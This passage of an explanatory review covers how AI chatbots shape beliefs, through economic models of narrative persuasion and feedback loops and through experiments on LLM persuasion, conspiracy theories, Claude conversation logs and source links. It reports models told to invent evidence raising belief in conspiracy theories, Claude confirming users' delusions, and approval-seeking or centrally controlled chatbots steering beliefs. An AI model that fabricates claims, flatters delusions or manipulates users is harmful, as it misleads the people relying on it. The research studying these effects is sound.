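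There is more direct evidence on the assumption that receivers don't discount a story for its source's bias. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek. Participants read a message that argued against their position on a policy, such as a case against vaccination for people who supported it. Everyone read the same message, but some believed a person had written it and others believed an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI were more open to the argument, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile towards the other side. The researchers found that people regard AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human source.

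People who are open to an argument may still reject it, and they don't always discount human sources. In Barron and Fries's experiment, telling investors what their advisor stood to gain barely improved their estimates. Still, a small difference in scepticism can matter. Pat, the investor from the earlier example, thinks 20% of funds are good. A broker could persuade him that a fund with high returns was at most 57% likely to be good, which is enough for him to invest. If Pat marks down the fit of a suspect story by more than one-eighth, that limit falls below the 50% he needs to invest, and no story can persuade him to do so. If he marks down a broker's story by a fifth but takes a chatbot's at face value, the chatbot can persuade him to buy a fund that the broker could not.

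The last assumption is that receivers ignore that the narrator chose the story after seeing the data. A chatbot user often types in the data herself, so she knows the story came after it. But she doesn't see how many other stories the model could have told about the same data. A reader of one of Novy-Marx and Velikov's machine-written finance papers would have had no reminder that the model had also explained the same pattern in other ways.

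The assumptions therefore fit many chatbot users about as well as they fit a broker's clients, and the assumption about biased sources may fit chatbot users better. The theory's predictions then depend on the narrator's goals.

### Private messages to Pat and Oscar

A narrator who wants to move beliefs towards a target does best with a story that fits just well enough for the receiver to accept it, because stories that fit better move beliefs less. He therefore needs to know what each receiver already believes, and a story that works on one receiver may fail with another.

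Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this by adding a second investor, Oscar. He thinks 40% of funds are good. By default he also thinks that 64% of good funds and 64% of bad ones have high returns, so high returns are no evidence that a fund is good. Like Pat, he invests only if he thinks the fund is at least 50% likely to be good. The broker can tell either of them that all good funds have high returns, and then choose what to say about bad ones.

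| Story | Fit for Pat | Pat's belief that the fund is good | Fit for Oscar | Oscar's belief that the fund is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own default | 35% | 43% | 64% | 40% |
| 18.75% of bad funds have high returns | 35% | 57% | 51% | 40% (he rejects the story) |
| 40% of bad funds have high returns | 52% | 38% | 64% | 62.5% |

In private, the broker tells Pat the 18.75% story and Oscar the 40% story, and both invest. No single story would persuade both, because the broker must put the share of bad funds with high returns at 25% or less to persuade Pat, and Oscar won't accept any share below 40%. Publishing both stories would also fail, because the one meant for Oscar fits Pat's beliefs better, so Pat would choose it and end up at 38%.

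A public story can even backfire. If Pat had started at 25%, his default explanation would have taken him to exactly 50%, and he would have invested without persuasion. Oscar's story would have lowered him to 45%.

In the theory, private messages help a narrator only when the people in his audience differ in both their prior beliefs and their defaults. If the investors had had the same prior beliefs or the same default, one public story would have been enough.

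Applying this to chatbots requires only a small inference. Pat and Oscar would read the same newspaper column, but a chatbot answers each of them separately, and the way they phrase their questions may reveal their beliefs. A company or government that controlled the answers could therefore persuade a mixed audience that no single broadcast could persuade. Neither investor would learn that the other had received a different account of the same fund, and a journalist who tested the chatbot would see only the version meant for her.

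### Stories told before the facts arrive

The broker knew that the fund had done well, but Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, considers a narrator who has to speak before the data exist or who never sees them. She argues that he can supply several stories, and the data will then determine which one the receiver adopts.

Her main example is a politician who wants a voter to regard him as the legitimate winner whatever result the officials announce. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that he will really win. He tells her before the election that the count is probably fair, meaning that officials announce the true winner 90% of the time. He or his allies also tell her that it may be rigged, in which case officials will announce his defeat 95% of the time, however people vote. (The numbers are invented.)

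| Announced result | Fit of the fair story | Fit of the rigged story | Her belief that he really won |
|---|---|---|---|
| He won | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| He lost | 42% | 95% | 60% |

If she had heard only the fair story, an announced defeat would have cut her belief to 14%. With a single story, her possible beliefs after the announcement must average to the 60% she started with, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. Aina shows that two well-chosen stories can instead raise her belief after either result.

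A narrator can't always produce the beliefs he wants, because a story designed for one result may fit the other better. Extreme enough stories could make the voter certain, whatever the officials announced, that the politician had won, but no set of stories could make her certain in both cases that he had lost. Aina proves that when there are two possible truths and two possible observations, people are easier to manipulate the closer their initial beliefs are to 50–50. At exactly 50–50, a narrator can give them any beliefs he likes.

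Chatbots often see the user's data, so the original theory applies to many conversations. But people also ask for advice about things that haven't happened yet. One of Aina's other examples is a student who thinks a good grade would be strong evidence about her ability and a bad grade weak evidence. A reassuring assistant could give her both ideas in separate conversations without any plan to mislead her. Aina's result requires only that the receiver has heard both stories and later uses whichever fits the outcome, so it holds even if the stories come from different narrators with no strategy.

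### A narrator that wants approval

Most chatbots aren't selling investment funds or running for office, but training on user feedback rewards them for answers that people approve of, as the section on deceptive explanations described. If people approve of stories that fit what they already believe, the theory implies that this training favors stories that leave beliefs unchanged, because the best-fitting story says that the data were bound to turn out as they did.

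For Pat, this story is that it was a good year and every fund had high returns. Its fit is 100%, and it leaves his belief that the fund is good at 20%. If his default explanation was correct, that belief should have risen to 43%, so he has lost some information. He is unlikely to notice, because the story sounds reasonable and his belief hasn't changed.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that a narrator has an advantage when he wants to keep the audience close to its prior beliefs. One might infer that an approval-seeking AI would drift towards such stories, making people slower to learn from events. In the Bayesian models of sycophancy, by contrast, users spiral into greater certainty as the chatbot supplies new examples or headlines. Here the AI only interprets facts that users already have, and they stay as uncertain as before.

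Agreement may strengthen a belief as well as preserve it. In surveys by Willer and colleagues, which Walsh also describes, AI-written messages in favour of policies such as a carbon tax had the strongest effects on people who already supported the policy. But the messages could contain new arguments, so the surveys don't test the effect of interpretation alone.

### When narrators compete

Hearing from several AI systems with opposing aims may not make people safer. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition between interpretations need not bring out the truth. In standard economic theories, competition often does, because narrators compete by revealing information.

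The founder's first two startups failed and his next three succeeded. The correct forecast for his sixth is 57%, while the investor's forecast before she saw his record was 50%. Suppose the founder wants her forecast to be high and a rival wants it to be low. Any story that raises it above 50% has a fit below 100%, so the rival can beat it by saying that this record was inevitable, however able the founder is. That story fits perfectly and returns her forecast to 50%. The founder can do the same to any story that lowers her forecast. If she is open to every interpretation, 50% is the only forecast that neither of them can shift to their advantage, so she learns nothing from the record.

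An honest narrator is at a disadvantage because the true story attributes much of the record to chance. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a false story can lead the investor to the correct beliefs while fitting the record 29 times as well as the truth. The founder could raise the forecast to about 99% when competing with the truth, but to only 76% when competing with that false story. A chatbot that says part of a pattern is probably noise would be at the same disadvantage against a rival that explains all of it.

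Adding more narrators doesn't fix this. Correct beliefs that survive competition between a few narrators may not survive when others join. It is always possible for the receiver to end up with their prior beliefs, however many narrators compete. Facts that allow only one reading are an exception. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example of a trial, the prosecution and the defence cancel out each other's accounts of a weak alibi, but blood on the defendant's hands still counts. If jurors will consider only some of the possible stories, competition weakens the effect of the ambiguous evidence without removing it.

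The theory suggests that the number of AI systems matters less than whether their aims conflict. If every popular assistant had the same aim, it predicts that users would read too much into events. If rival campaigns each used AI to interpret the same unemployment figures, voters would read too little into them. This would be hard to recognise as persuasion, because opinions would hardly change.

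### Which story has the advantage, the first or the last?

The results on competition assume that narrators speak at the same time. In practice, a person may ask a chatbot about an event and then read a newspaper report the next day. Economists disagree about which source has the advantage.

Burkovskaya and Starkov argue that Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory favours the last speaker. They imagine applying it to one narrator after another. Their example is the history of arguments over whether trade unions raise wages. Each side can reply with a story that fits the data slightly better, so the receiver switches every time. The switching would stop once somebody said the data had been inevitable, unless narrators kept bringing in new evidence.

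However, this sequence is their own extension of the theory. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's working paper contains a different one, in which the first story changes the receiver's beliefs before she judges the next. In this version the first speaker can have the advantage. Suppose a jury thinks a defendant is 40% likely to be guilty and will convict above 50%. The evidence comes in two halves, and each has a fit of 1/2 under the jury's default, so each speaker can at most double the jury's belief in his side. If the prosecutor speaks first, he raises the probability of guilt to 80%. The defence can then only double the probability of innocence from 20% to 40%, so the jury convicts. If the defence speaks first, it can make the jury certain of innocence, and the prosecutor cannot change the jury's mind. If they speak at the same time, the jury stays at 40% and acquits.

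*Causal Persuasion* reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Its narrators choose which facts to reveal as well as how to explain them, and a careful receiver accepts a causal claim only when the known facts rule out every alternative. In the main example, people with MBAs earn more, but only because ability and social skills lead people both to take MBAs and to earn more. A business school wants an employee to believe that the degree itself raises pay, so it tells her about work experience. Experience is unrelated to having an MBA overall, but the two are related among people who earn the same, because those with little experience must owe their pay to something else. The employee has not thought of ability and social skills, so she concludes that the MBA is the cause. The facts also seem to rule out the reverse explanation, that high pay leads people to take MBAs, because experience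 would then raise pay and so be related to MBAs overall.

Her employer wants to dissuade her. If he had spoken first, he could have pointed to a scholarship lottery whose winners earn no more than its losers. She would have concluded that high earners choose to take MBAs, which is also false but would have kept her from believing the school's claim. After the school has spoken, the lottery is no longer enough, because no causal story about pay, MBAs, experience and the lottery fits all the facts, so the employer has to reveal both ability and social skills. In general, one or two well-chosen facts can be enough to establish a causal claim, but a narrator must account for every common cause to show that no causal link exists.

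This first-mover advantage depends partly on an artificial rule that a narrator can reveal a fact only if he also offers a causal story that fits everything revealed so far. In practice, a sensible employee who learned that lottery winners earn no more would begin to doubt the school's claim even if nobody offered a replacement. The theory also assumes that people know exactly how the facts are related, while Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory is mostly about noisy records. Still, the theory also gives a less artificial reason for the advantage, which is that a less careful receiver accepts any causal claim consistent with what she knows and keeps it until something refutes it.

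When a person consults an assistant first, its influence depends on how she treats its answer. If she regards it as one candidate among several, a better-fitting story from a later source can replace it. If the answer becomes part of what she believes, she will judge later sources by it, and the assistant's influence will last. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may depend on whether she has had time to absorb the first argument before she meets the next. The dispute makes no difference for people who never consult a second source, or who ask the same assistant what to make of the newspaper report, because the assistant gives them both the first and the last explanation they hear.

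### Many users and one shared source

So far we have considered each receiver separately. When millions of people consult the same AI, it may also learn from them, through their conversations or what they publish. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback loop could make false beliefs permanent across a whole population.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making her own noisy measurements. In every round the AI combines the users' beliefs and passes the result back, and each user treats it as independent information. In fact it already contains her own earlier belief, so she counts the same evidence twice. λ₁ (lambda) is the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. The group never settles on the truth if

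(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor that multiplies old confidence each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. If the factor is above 1, old confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later evidence. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

Qiu and colleagues call this condition weak because, with 100 users, both weights need only exceed 0.1. It is weak only because the AI adds up its users' confidence as if they had formed their beliefs independently. If the AI averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human beliefs, would work against lock-in.

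They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which discussed contested opinions from an internet forum. Another copy played a trusted authority that based its views on theirs. In one run, about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps and were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. The setup almost guaranteed some convergence, because the authority had no information except the group's opinions and the researchers told the agents how much to trust it.

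In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models, the range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In some cases, however, diversity increased over time. A new version may also attract different users or tasks, which could narrow the range of concepts without changing what anyone believes. Even a real loss of diversity would not show that people were converging on something false.

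Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a similar loop with less drastic results. People start with one piece of information each and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI also averages everyone's beliefs and reports back:

AI's next answer = ρ × its last answer + (1 − ρ) × a weighted average of current beliefs.

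The researchers compare the belief people finally agree on with the plain average of everything they knew at the start. People listen mostly to their own group, so the majority's views already count for too much, and an AI that updates quickly learns this distortion and feeds it back to them. When it is uncertain who listens to whom, no way of weighting the training data reliably improves on having no AI if the AI updates too fast, but some weightings do if it updates slowly enough, meaning that ρ (rho) is high enough.

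The comparison of shared and specialised sources bears most directly on a world with few AI systems. Separate sources, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improved learning in every case. Replacing them with one global AI made learning worse on at least one topic. But nobody in this model receives new evidence after the start, so the AI can only redistribute what people already know. The model leaves out a chatbot's ability to read new research or check a claim against official records.

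### Losing the knowledge that limits persuasion

A shared source could do harm even if its advice were excellent. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision takes both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and that people acquire both through the same effort. An investor who works out what suits her also learns how bonds behave, and a little of that knowledge spreads to others. AI advice about her own situation gives her less reason to make the effort. She makes a better decision today but adds less to the general knowledge that everyone, including the AI, will draw on later.

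If people cut their effort sharply and the AI is accurate enough, the only stable outcome is that general knowledge disappears. Welfare is therefore highest at an intermediate level of accuracy. The researchers consider deliberately making the advice less precise. They cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, as evidence that AI is already displacing shared learning.

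Such a collapse is far from certain. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that it happens only if people respond to AI by greatly reducing their effort, a condition that summaries often drop. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has identical cohorts and no overlapping generations, and argues that adding overlapping generations would change its conclusions about stability. In one of the paper's own extensions, AI generates some new knowledge without human effort, and general knowledge shrinks without vanishing. The original result therefore applies less as AI systems become able to discover more on their own.

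The paper is about lost knowledge, not false stories, but the two are probably connected. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, a default explanation that fits the data well and facts that allow only one interpretation protect people from a narrator's influence. Someone who has learned less about bonds has fewer such explanations and facts, so a narrator can change her beliefs more.

### Reasons to expect less

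The strongest predictions above are about a narrator with a target belief, and AI companies have no such target for most of the questions their systems answer. OpenAI gains nothing if a user blames a headache on one cause rather than another. Companies do have a stake in what users believe about some topics, including their own products and regulation, and advertisers or governments may have a stake in others. On all other topics, AI systems are better described as approval-seeking narrators, which the theory predicts will leave beliefs mostly unchanged.

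AI systems also disagree with one another. In Gao and Xiao's study of trading data, even two models from the same company usually chose different measures of market efficiency. Such disagreement makes a single worldwide interpretation less likely, but it helps only people who consult more than one system. Even then, the theory doesn't guarantee that competing interpretations will cancel out and leave people closer to the truth.

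A shared source can also correct errors. In the knowledge-collapse model, pooling what people have learned more effectively always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. A chatbot that supplies checkable facts makes it harder for other narrators to mislead people. If people really are more open to opposing views from an AI, they may also accept corrections from it that they would dismiss from a political opponent.

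The remaining danger is that everyone makes the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different adviser, and each adviser is right 90% of the time. On a typical question, about 100 people are misled, and the other 900 can correct them. If they all switch to one assistant that is right 95% of the time, the average number misled falls to 50. But on one question in 20, all 1,000 are misled, and none of them has heard a different answer.

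## How far conversations with AI have been shown to change beliefs

The theories in the previous section concern whole societies and many beliefs at once, but experiments have mostly measured how far a single conversation moves a person's opinion on one question.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. A model's effect is the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

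GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points on average, Grok-3 by 9.1, and GPT-4o by 8.6 or 11.8, depending on the version. Some participants only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, which moved their opinions by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as far as a conversation with the same model.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Developers can make a model more persuasive through its prompt or through post-training, which is any training after the main training on text. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%, though the gains look more modest when measured in points.

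| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 points |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 points |
| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

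For the last row, the models received the person's first rating and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age and party. None of the three ways the researchers tried of using this information added more than a point. This counts against the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring its message to each voter. Nearly all of the effect came from a general case with plenty of facts, so someone who controlled a popular assistant could shift opinions without knowing anything about its users.

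Tailoring could still matter in other ways. Every model, with or without a profile, could read the person's replies and answer her objections, so the 0.4 points measure only the value of knowing about her in advance. Answering objections may partly explain why conversations persuade more than written messages. The experiments also did not separately test the case where the theory predicts that private messages help most, when people start with different interpretations of the same facts and no single story would persuade them all.

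AI conversations seem to persuade partly through the number of factual claims they contain. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the settings that produced more claims also tended to produce a larger share of false ones. When prompted to give facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of settings, or 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

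The false claims may be a by-product of the volume of information rather than the reason it persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary factual prompt. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

A later comparison with human experts also suggests that AI persuades partly through the volume of claims it makes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 6.0 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. After coaching, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared when its replies had to be as short and slow as theirs, which cut its checkable claims from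 about 37 per conversation to 12. How strongly people suspected their partner of lying had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

### How long the change lasts

Three research teams used follow-up surveys to measure how much of the effect lasts. In one of the studies, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

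| Experiment | Delay | Effect right after the conversation | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1 month | about 9 points | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, support for lower fees | 5 weeks | about 13 points | about 40% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, comparison with experts | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | about 14% |

The rows cover different models and issues, so they don't form a single curve. The results also depend on the measure used. When Chen and colleagues averaged three questions about immigrants' access to support for college, 57% of the effect was left after five weeks. Still, most of the change had gone within months. In the longest follow-up, 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

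The biggest difference between the experiments and daily life is probably that a regular chatbot user might hear the same slant many times. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The result was encouraging because such beliefs are thought to be hard to change with evidence.

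Costello and colleagues later tested whether the same method could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. They recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory of their own choosing, rating their belief between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence, except in the third row of the table.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | When it argued against |
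|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, arguing against a conspiracy theory did not consistently change beliefs more on average than arguing for it, but it produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. GPT-5.2 was an exception to the pattern in the table. It usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, so belief fell by 14.0 points. How easily someone can use a chatbot to spread a conspiracy theory therefore depends a good deal on the chatbot's developer.

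Instructing GPT-4o to use only true claims cut its effect in favour of the theories by about two-thirds. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which it did not argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard one, although only 5.9% of its supporting claims were false. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a factual but sycophantic bot similarly misled people by choosing which truths to tell.

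Corrections more than reversed the increase in belief. After hearing the case for a theory, participants learned that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI with the full transcript rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below.

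These were close to ideal conditions for correcting a false belief, since the correction was immediate and specific and included an admission that the AI had misled people. Someone who picks up a false theory from a chatbot at home may get no correction. The researchers corrected everyone before they left, for good ethical reasons, so the experiments can't show how long the new beliefs would have lasted. The evidence on how long changes last covers only reductions in belief.

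People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

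### When in a conversation beliefs move

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show when people changed their minds. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a tool called PersuasionTrace to ask people for a new rating after every message from GPT-5. GPT-5 always argued against the side the person leaned towards, and most conversations had four turns.

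The researchers sorted 84 of these records into two groups by how people's beliefs changed during the conversation. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on a 100-point scale. The beliefs of the other 40 jumped early in the conversation, drifted partly back and then settled about 44 points closer.

The average for all 84 is about 23 points, which is not typical of either group. If people in the larger experiments reacted the same way, an average effect of 10 points would mean that a minority changed their minds considerably and most barely changed them. The early jump also suggests that longer conversations would not necessarily persuade people more.

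The grouping is tentative, however. The sorting method splits people into groups even if their reactions vary smoothly, and Moore and colleagues say the split largely came from how much people's ratings moved in total. Being asked for ratings repeatedly may also have made people try to be consistent. A second finding, that messages relying more on authority went with smaller changes in belief, is equally tentative. It appeared both among 32 of the study's participants and in an older set of 750 debates.

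### Evidence from ordinary use

The people in these experiments were paid to talk to a model that was trying to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models screened the conversations and rated each one's potential to distort the user's picture of reality. They rated that potential severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief.

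Claude rarely made things up in the conversations with moderate or severe potential. More often it confirmed what the user already suspected, most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. This is closer to the sycophancy described earlier than to the persuasion studied in the experiments. Users who sent feedback gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on that feedback could make these conversations more common.

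Sharma and colleagues regard the 0.048% as a lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never come back and mention it. But the figure could also be too high. If the rating model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would account for all of it. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but that check is too coarse to rule out such an error rate. The figure also counts conversations, not people, and the researchers could not know what users had believed beforehand. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that chat logs are more realistic than experiments but are not designed to show cause and effect.

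Some experiments have measured real actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

A shift on an opinion scale is a poor guide to what people will do. The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Across 15 combinations in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, although with so few combinations the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The second experiment had a similar result. The prompt to give facts was among the best at changing opinions but gained the fewest signatures, 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for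 the prompt that gained the most.

None of these experiments measured how people voted or what news they followed. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but that doesn't show that the conversations work.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 for video advertising. Almost all of the chatbot's cost comes from recruiting people to talk to it, and running it costs about five cents a conversation. Using real advertisements on Meta's platforms, the researchers paid $3.68 per conversation, or $2.64 when they offered participants a dollar. On a survey site, a conversation would cost $2.39. They assumed that each conversation raises the chance of support by 5 percentage points, the effect that remained after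 about a month in their first experiment. Dividing each cost by 0.05 gives $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

The comparison with advertising is much less reliable and doesn't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade voters. A video advertisement costs about five cents per view, and in the experiment a video had the same lasting effect as the chatbot. Because people often ignore advertisements, the researchers assumed that a video works only 1% as well in real life as in the experiment, which gives a cost of $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100. That 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts, and the median guess of 14% would give a cost of about $7. The researchers made no such adjustment for the chatbot. If it too worked only 14% as well in real life, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530.

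Reaching people at scale is also difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement that offered a dollar, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. But a company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit anyone, so trying to influence its users would cost it close to five cents per conversation.

### A changed opinion and a changed worldview

Most of these experiments measured opinions on a single issue. A change in worldview is larger because it affects a set of linked beliefs and how a person interprets new evidence. Someone who becomes 10 points more favourable to lower fees for undocumented students has changed her mind on one issue. If she also comes to believe that newspapers hide the truth about immigration, she will read later reports differently, and her new belief can lead her to dismiss reports that contradict it. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's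 theory, her belief about newspapers would be a new default interpretation, which she would apply to data she has not yet seen.

To measure such a change, researchers would have to record several linked beliefs before and after a conversation, wait, and then show the same ambiguous new evidence to people who had the conversation and people who did not. None of the studies above did all of this, though some did parts of it.

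Costello and colleagues found that when an AI argued for one conspiracy theory, belief in others that the conversation had not covered also rose, and when it argued against one, belief in others fell. This is evidence that linked beliefs can move together, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of ratings made right after the conversation. The corrections suggest that the first conversation did not change how participants weighed evidence. If it had taught them to dismiss whatever contradicted the theory, the rebuttals should have had little effect, but they more than reversed the change in belief. One short conversation may not be enough to change how people weigh evidence, or the admission that the AI had misled them may have made the difference.

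Moore and colleagues asked 76 people about a main belief and several related ones, before and after a conversation on a single topic. They used the answers to test a simulated person whose beliefs form a network, in which a change in one belief affects others. The links in the network stayed fixed. The researchers suggest letting them change in future versions, which would come closer to modelling how people switch from one causal story to another.

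The Claude conversations contain the clearest descriptions of a changed worldview. Some users who suspected that people were watching them came to treat technical glitches, coincidences and social media posts as proof, and eventually saw every new event as confirmation of a plot. Claude repeatedly told them they were right. But many of them already had the suspicion when they started talking to Claude, and it's impossible to tell from the logs whether they would have come to believe the same things without it.

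## Changing what people see beside an AI answer

The corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments came after an AI had misled people. It would be simpler to stop people from accepting wrong answers, and a developer can try to do that by changing what appears next to the answer. An ideal display would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers but just as many right ones. Many displays reduce both, which improves decisions only if the AI is wrong often enough.

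### Links to sources

In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 308 people answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, three links, or both. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity, and the researchers found that all of them were real and relevant, so participants could use them to check the answers.

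| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 64 seconds |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 82 seconds |

Adding links to answers that had no explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. The rise for right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). When the answer came with an explanation, adding links had smaller effects in the same directions.

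Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases that had them. Those who opened a link next to a wrong answer still accepted the answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who did not. That gap may overstate the benefit of reading the sources, because people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to click.

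The links were also better than many that chatbots provide. They tended to contain accurate information even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader could discover the error. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Several participants said links made an answer seem more credible, so poor links that nobody opens could increase overreliance.

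### Contradictions that readers can see

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in this experiment contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002). They accepted 73.2% without any explanation, so a contradiction mostly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation.

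There were only three contradictions, and Kim and colleagues had not planted them, so the choice of questions may account for part of the gap. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a contradiction would make people reject a right answer. Developers also can't count on contradictions to expose wrong answers. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training on approval made a model's arguments more consistent while its answers stayed about as inaccurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could highlight inconsistencies for its users, but they did not test this.

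### Retrieved passages and opposing arguments

An earlier experiment compared sources with explanations more directly by showing people the source text. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages. The third saw the claim with a verdict and explanation from GPT-3.5, whose verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims. The fourth saw GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim, and the fifth saw both the passages and the explanation.

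The table shows how often people reached the same verdict as GPT-3.5's explanation, including in the groups that did not see it.

| What people saw with the claim | Agreed with GPT-3.5 when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
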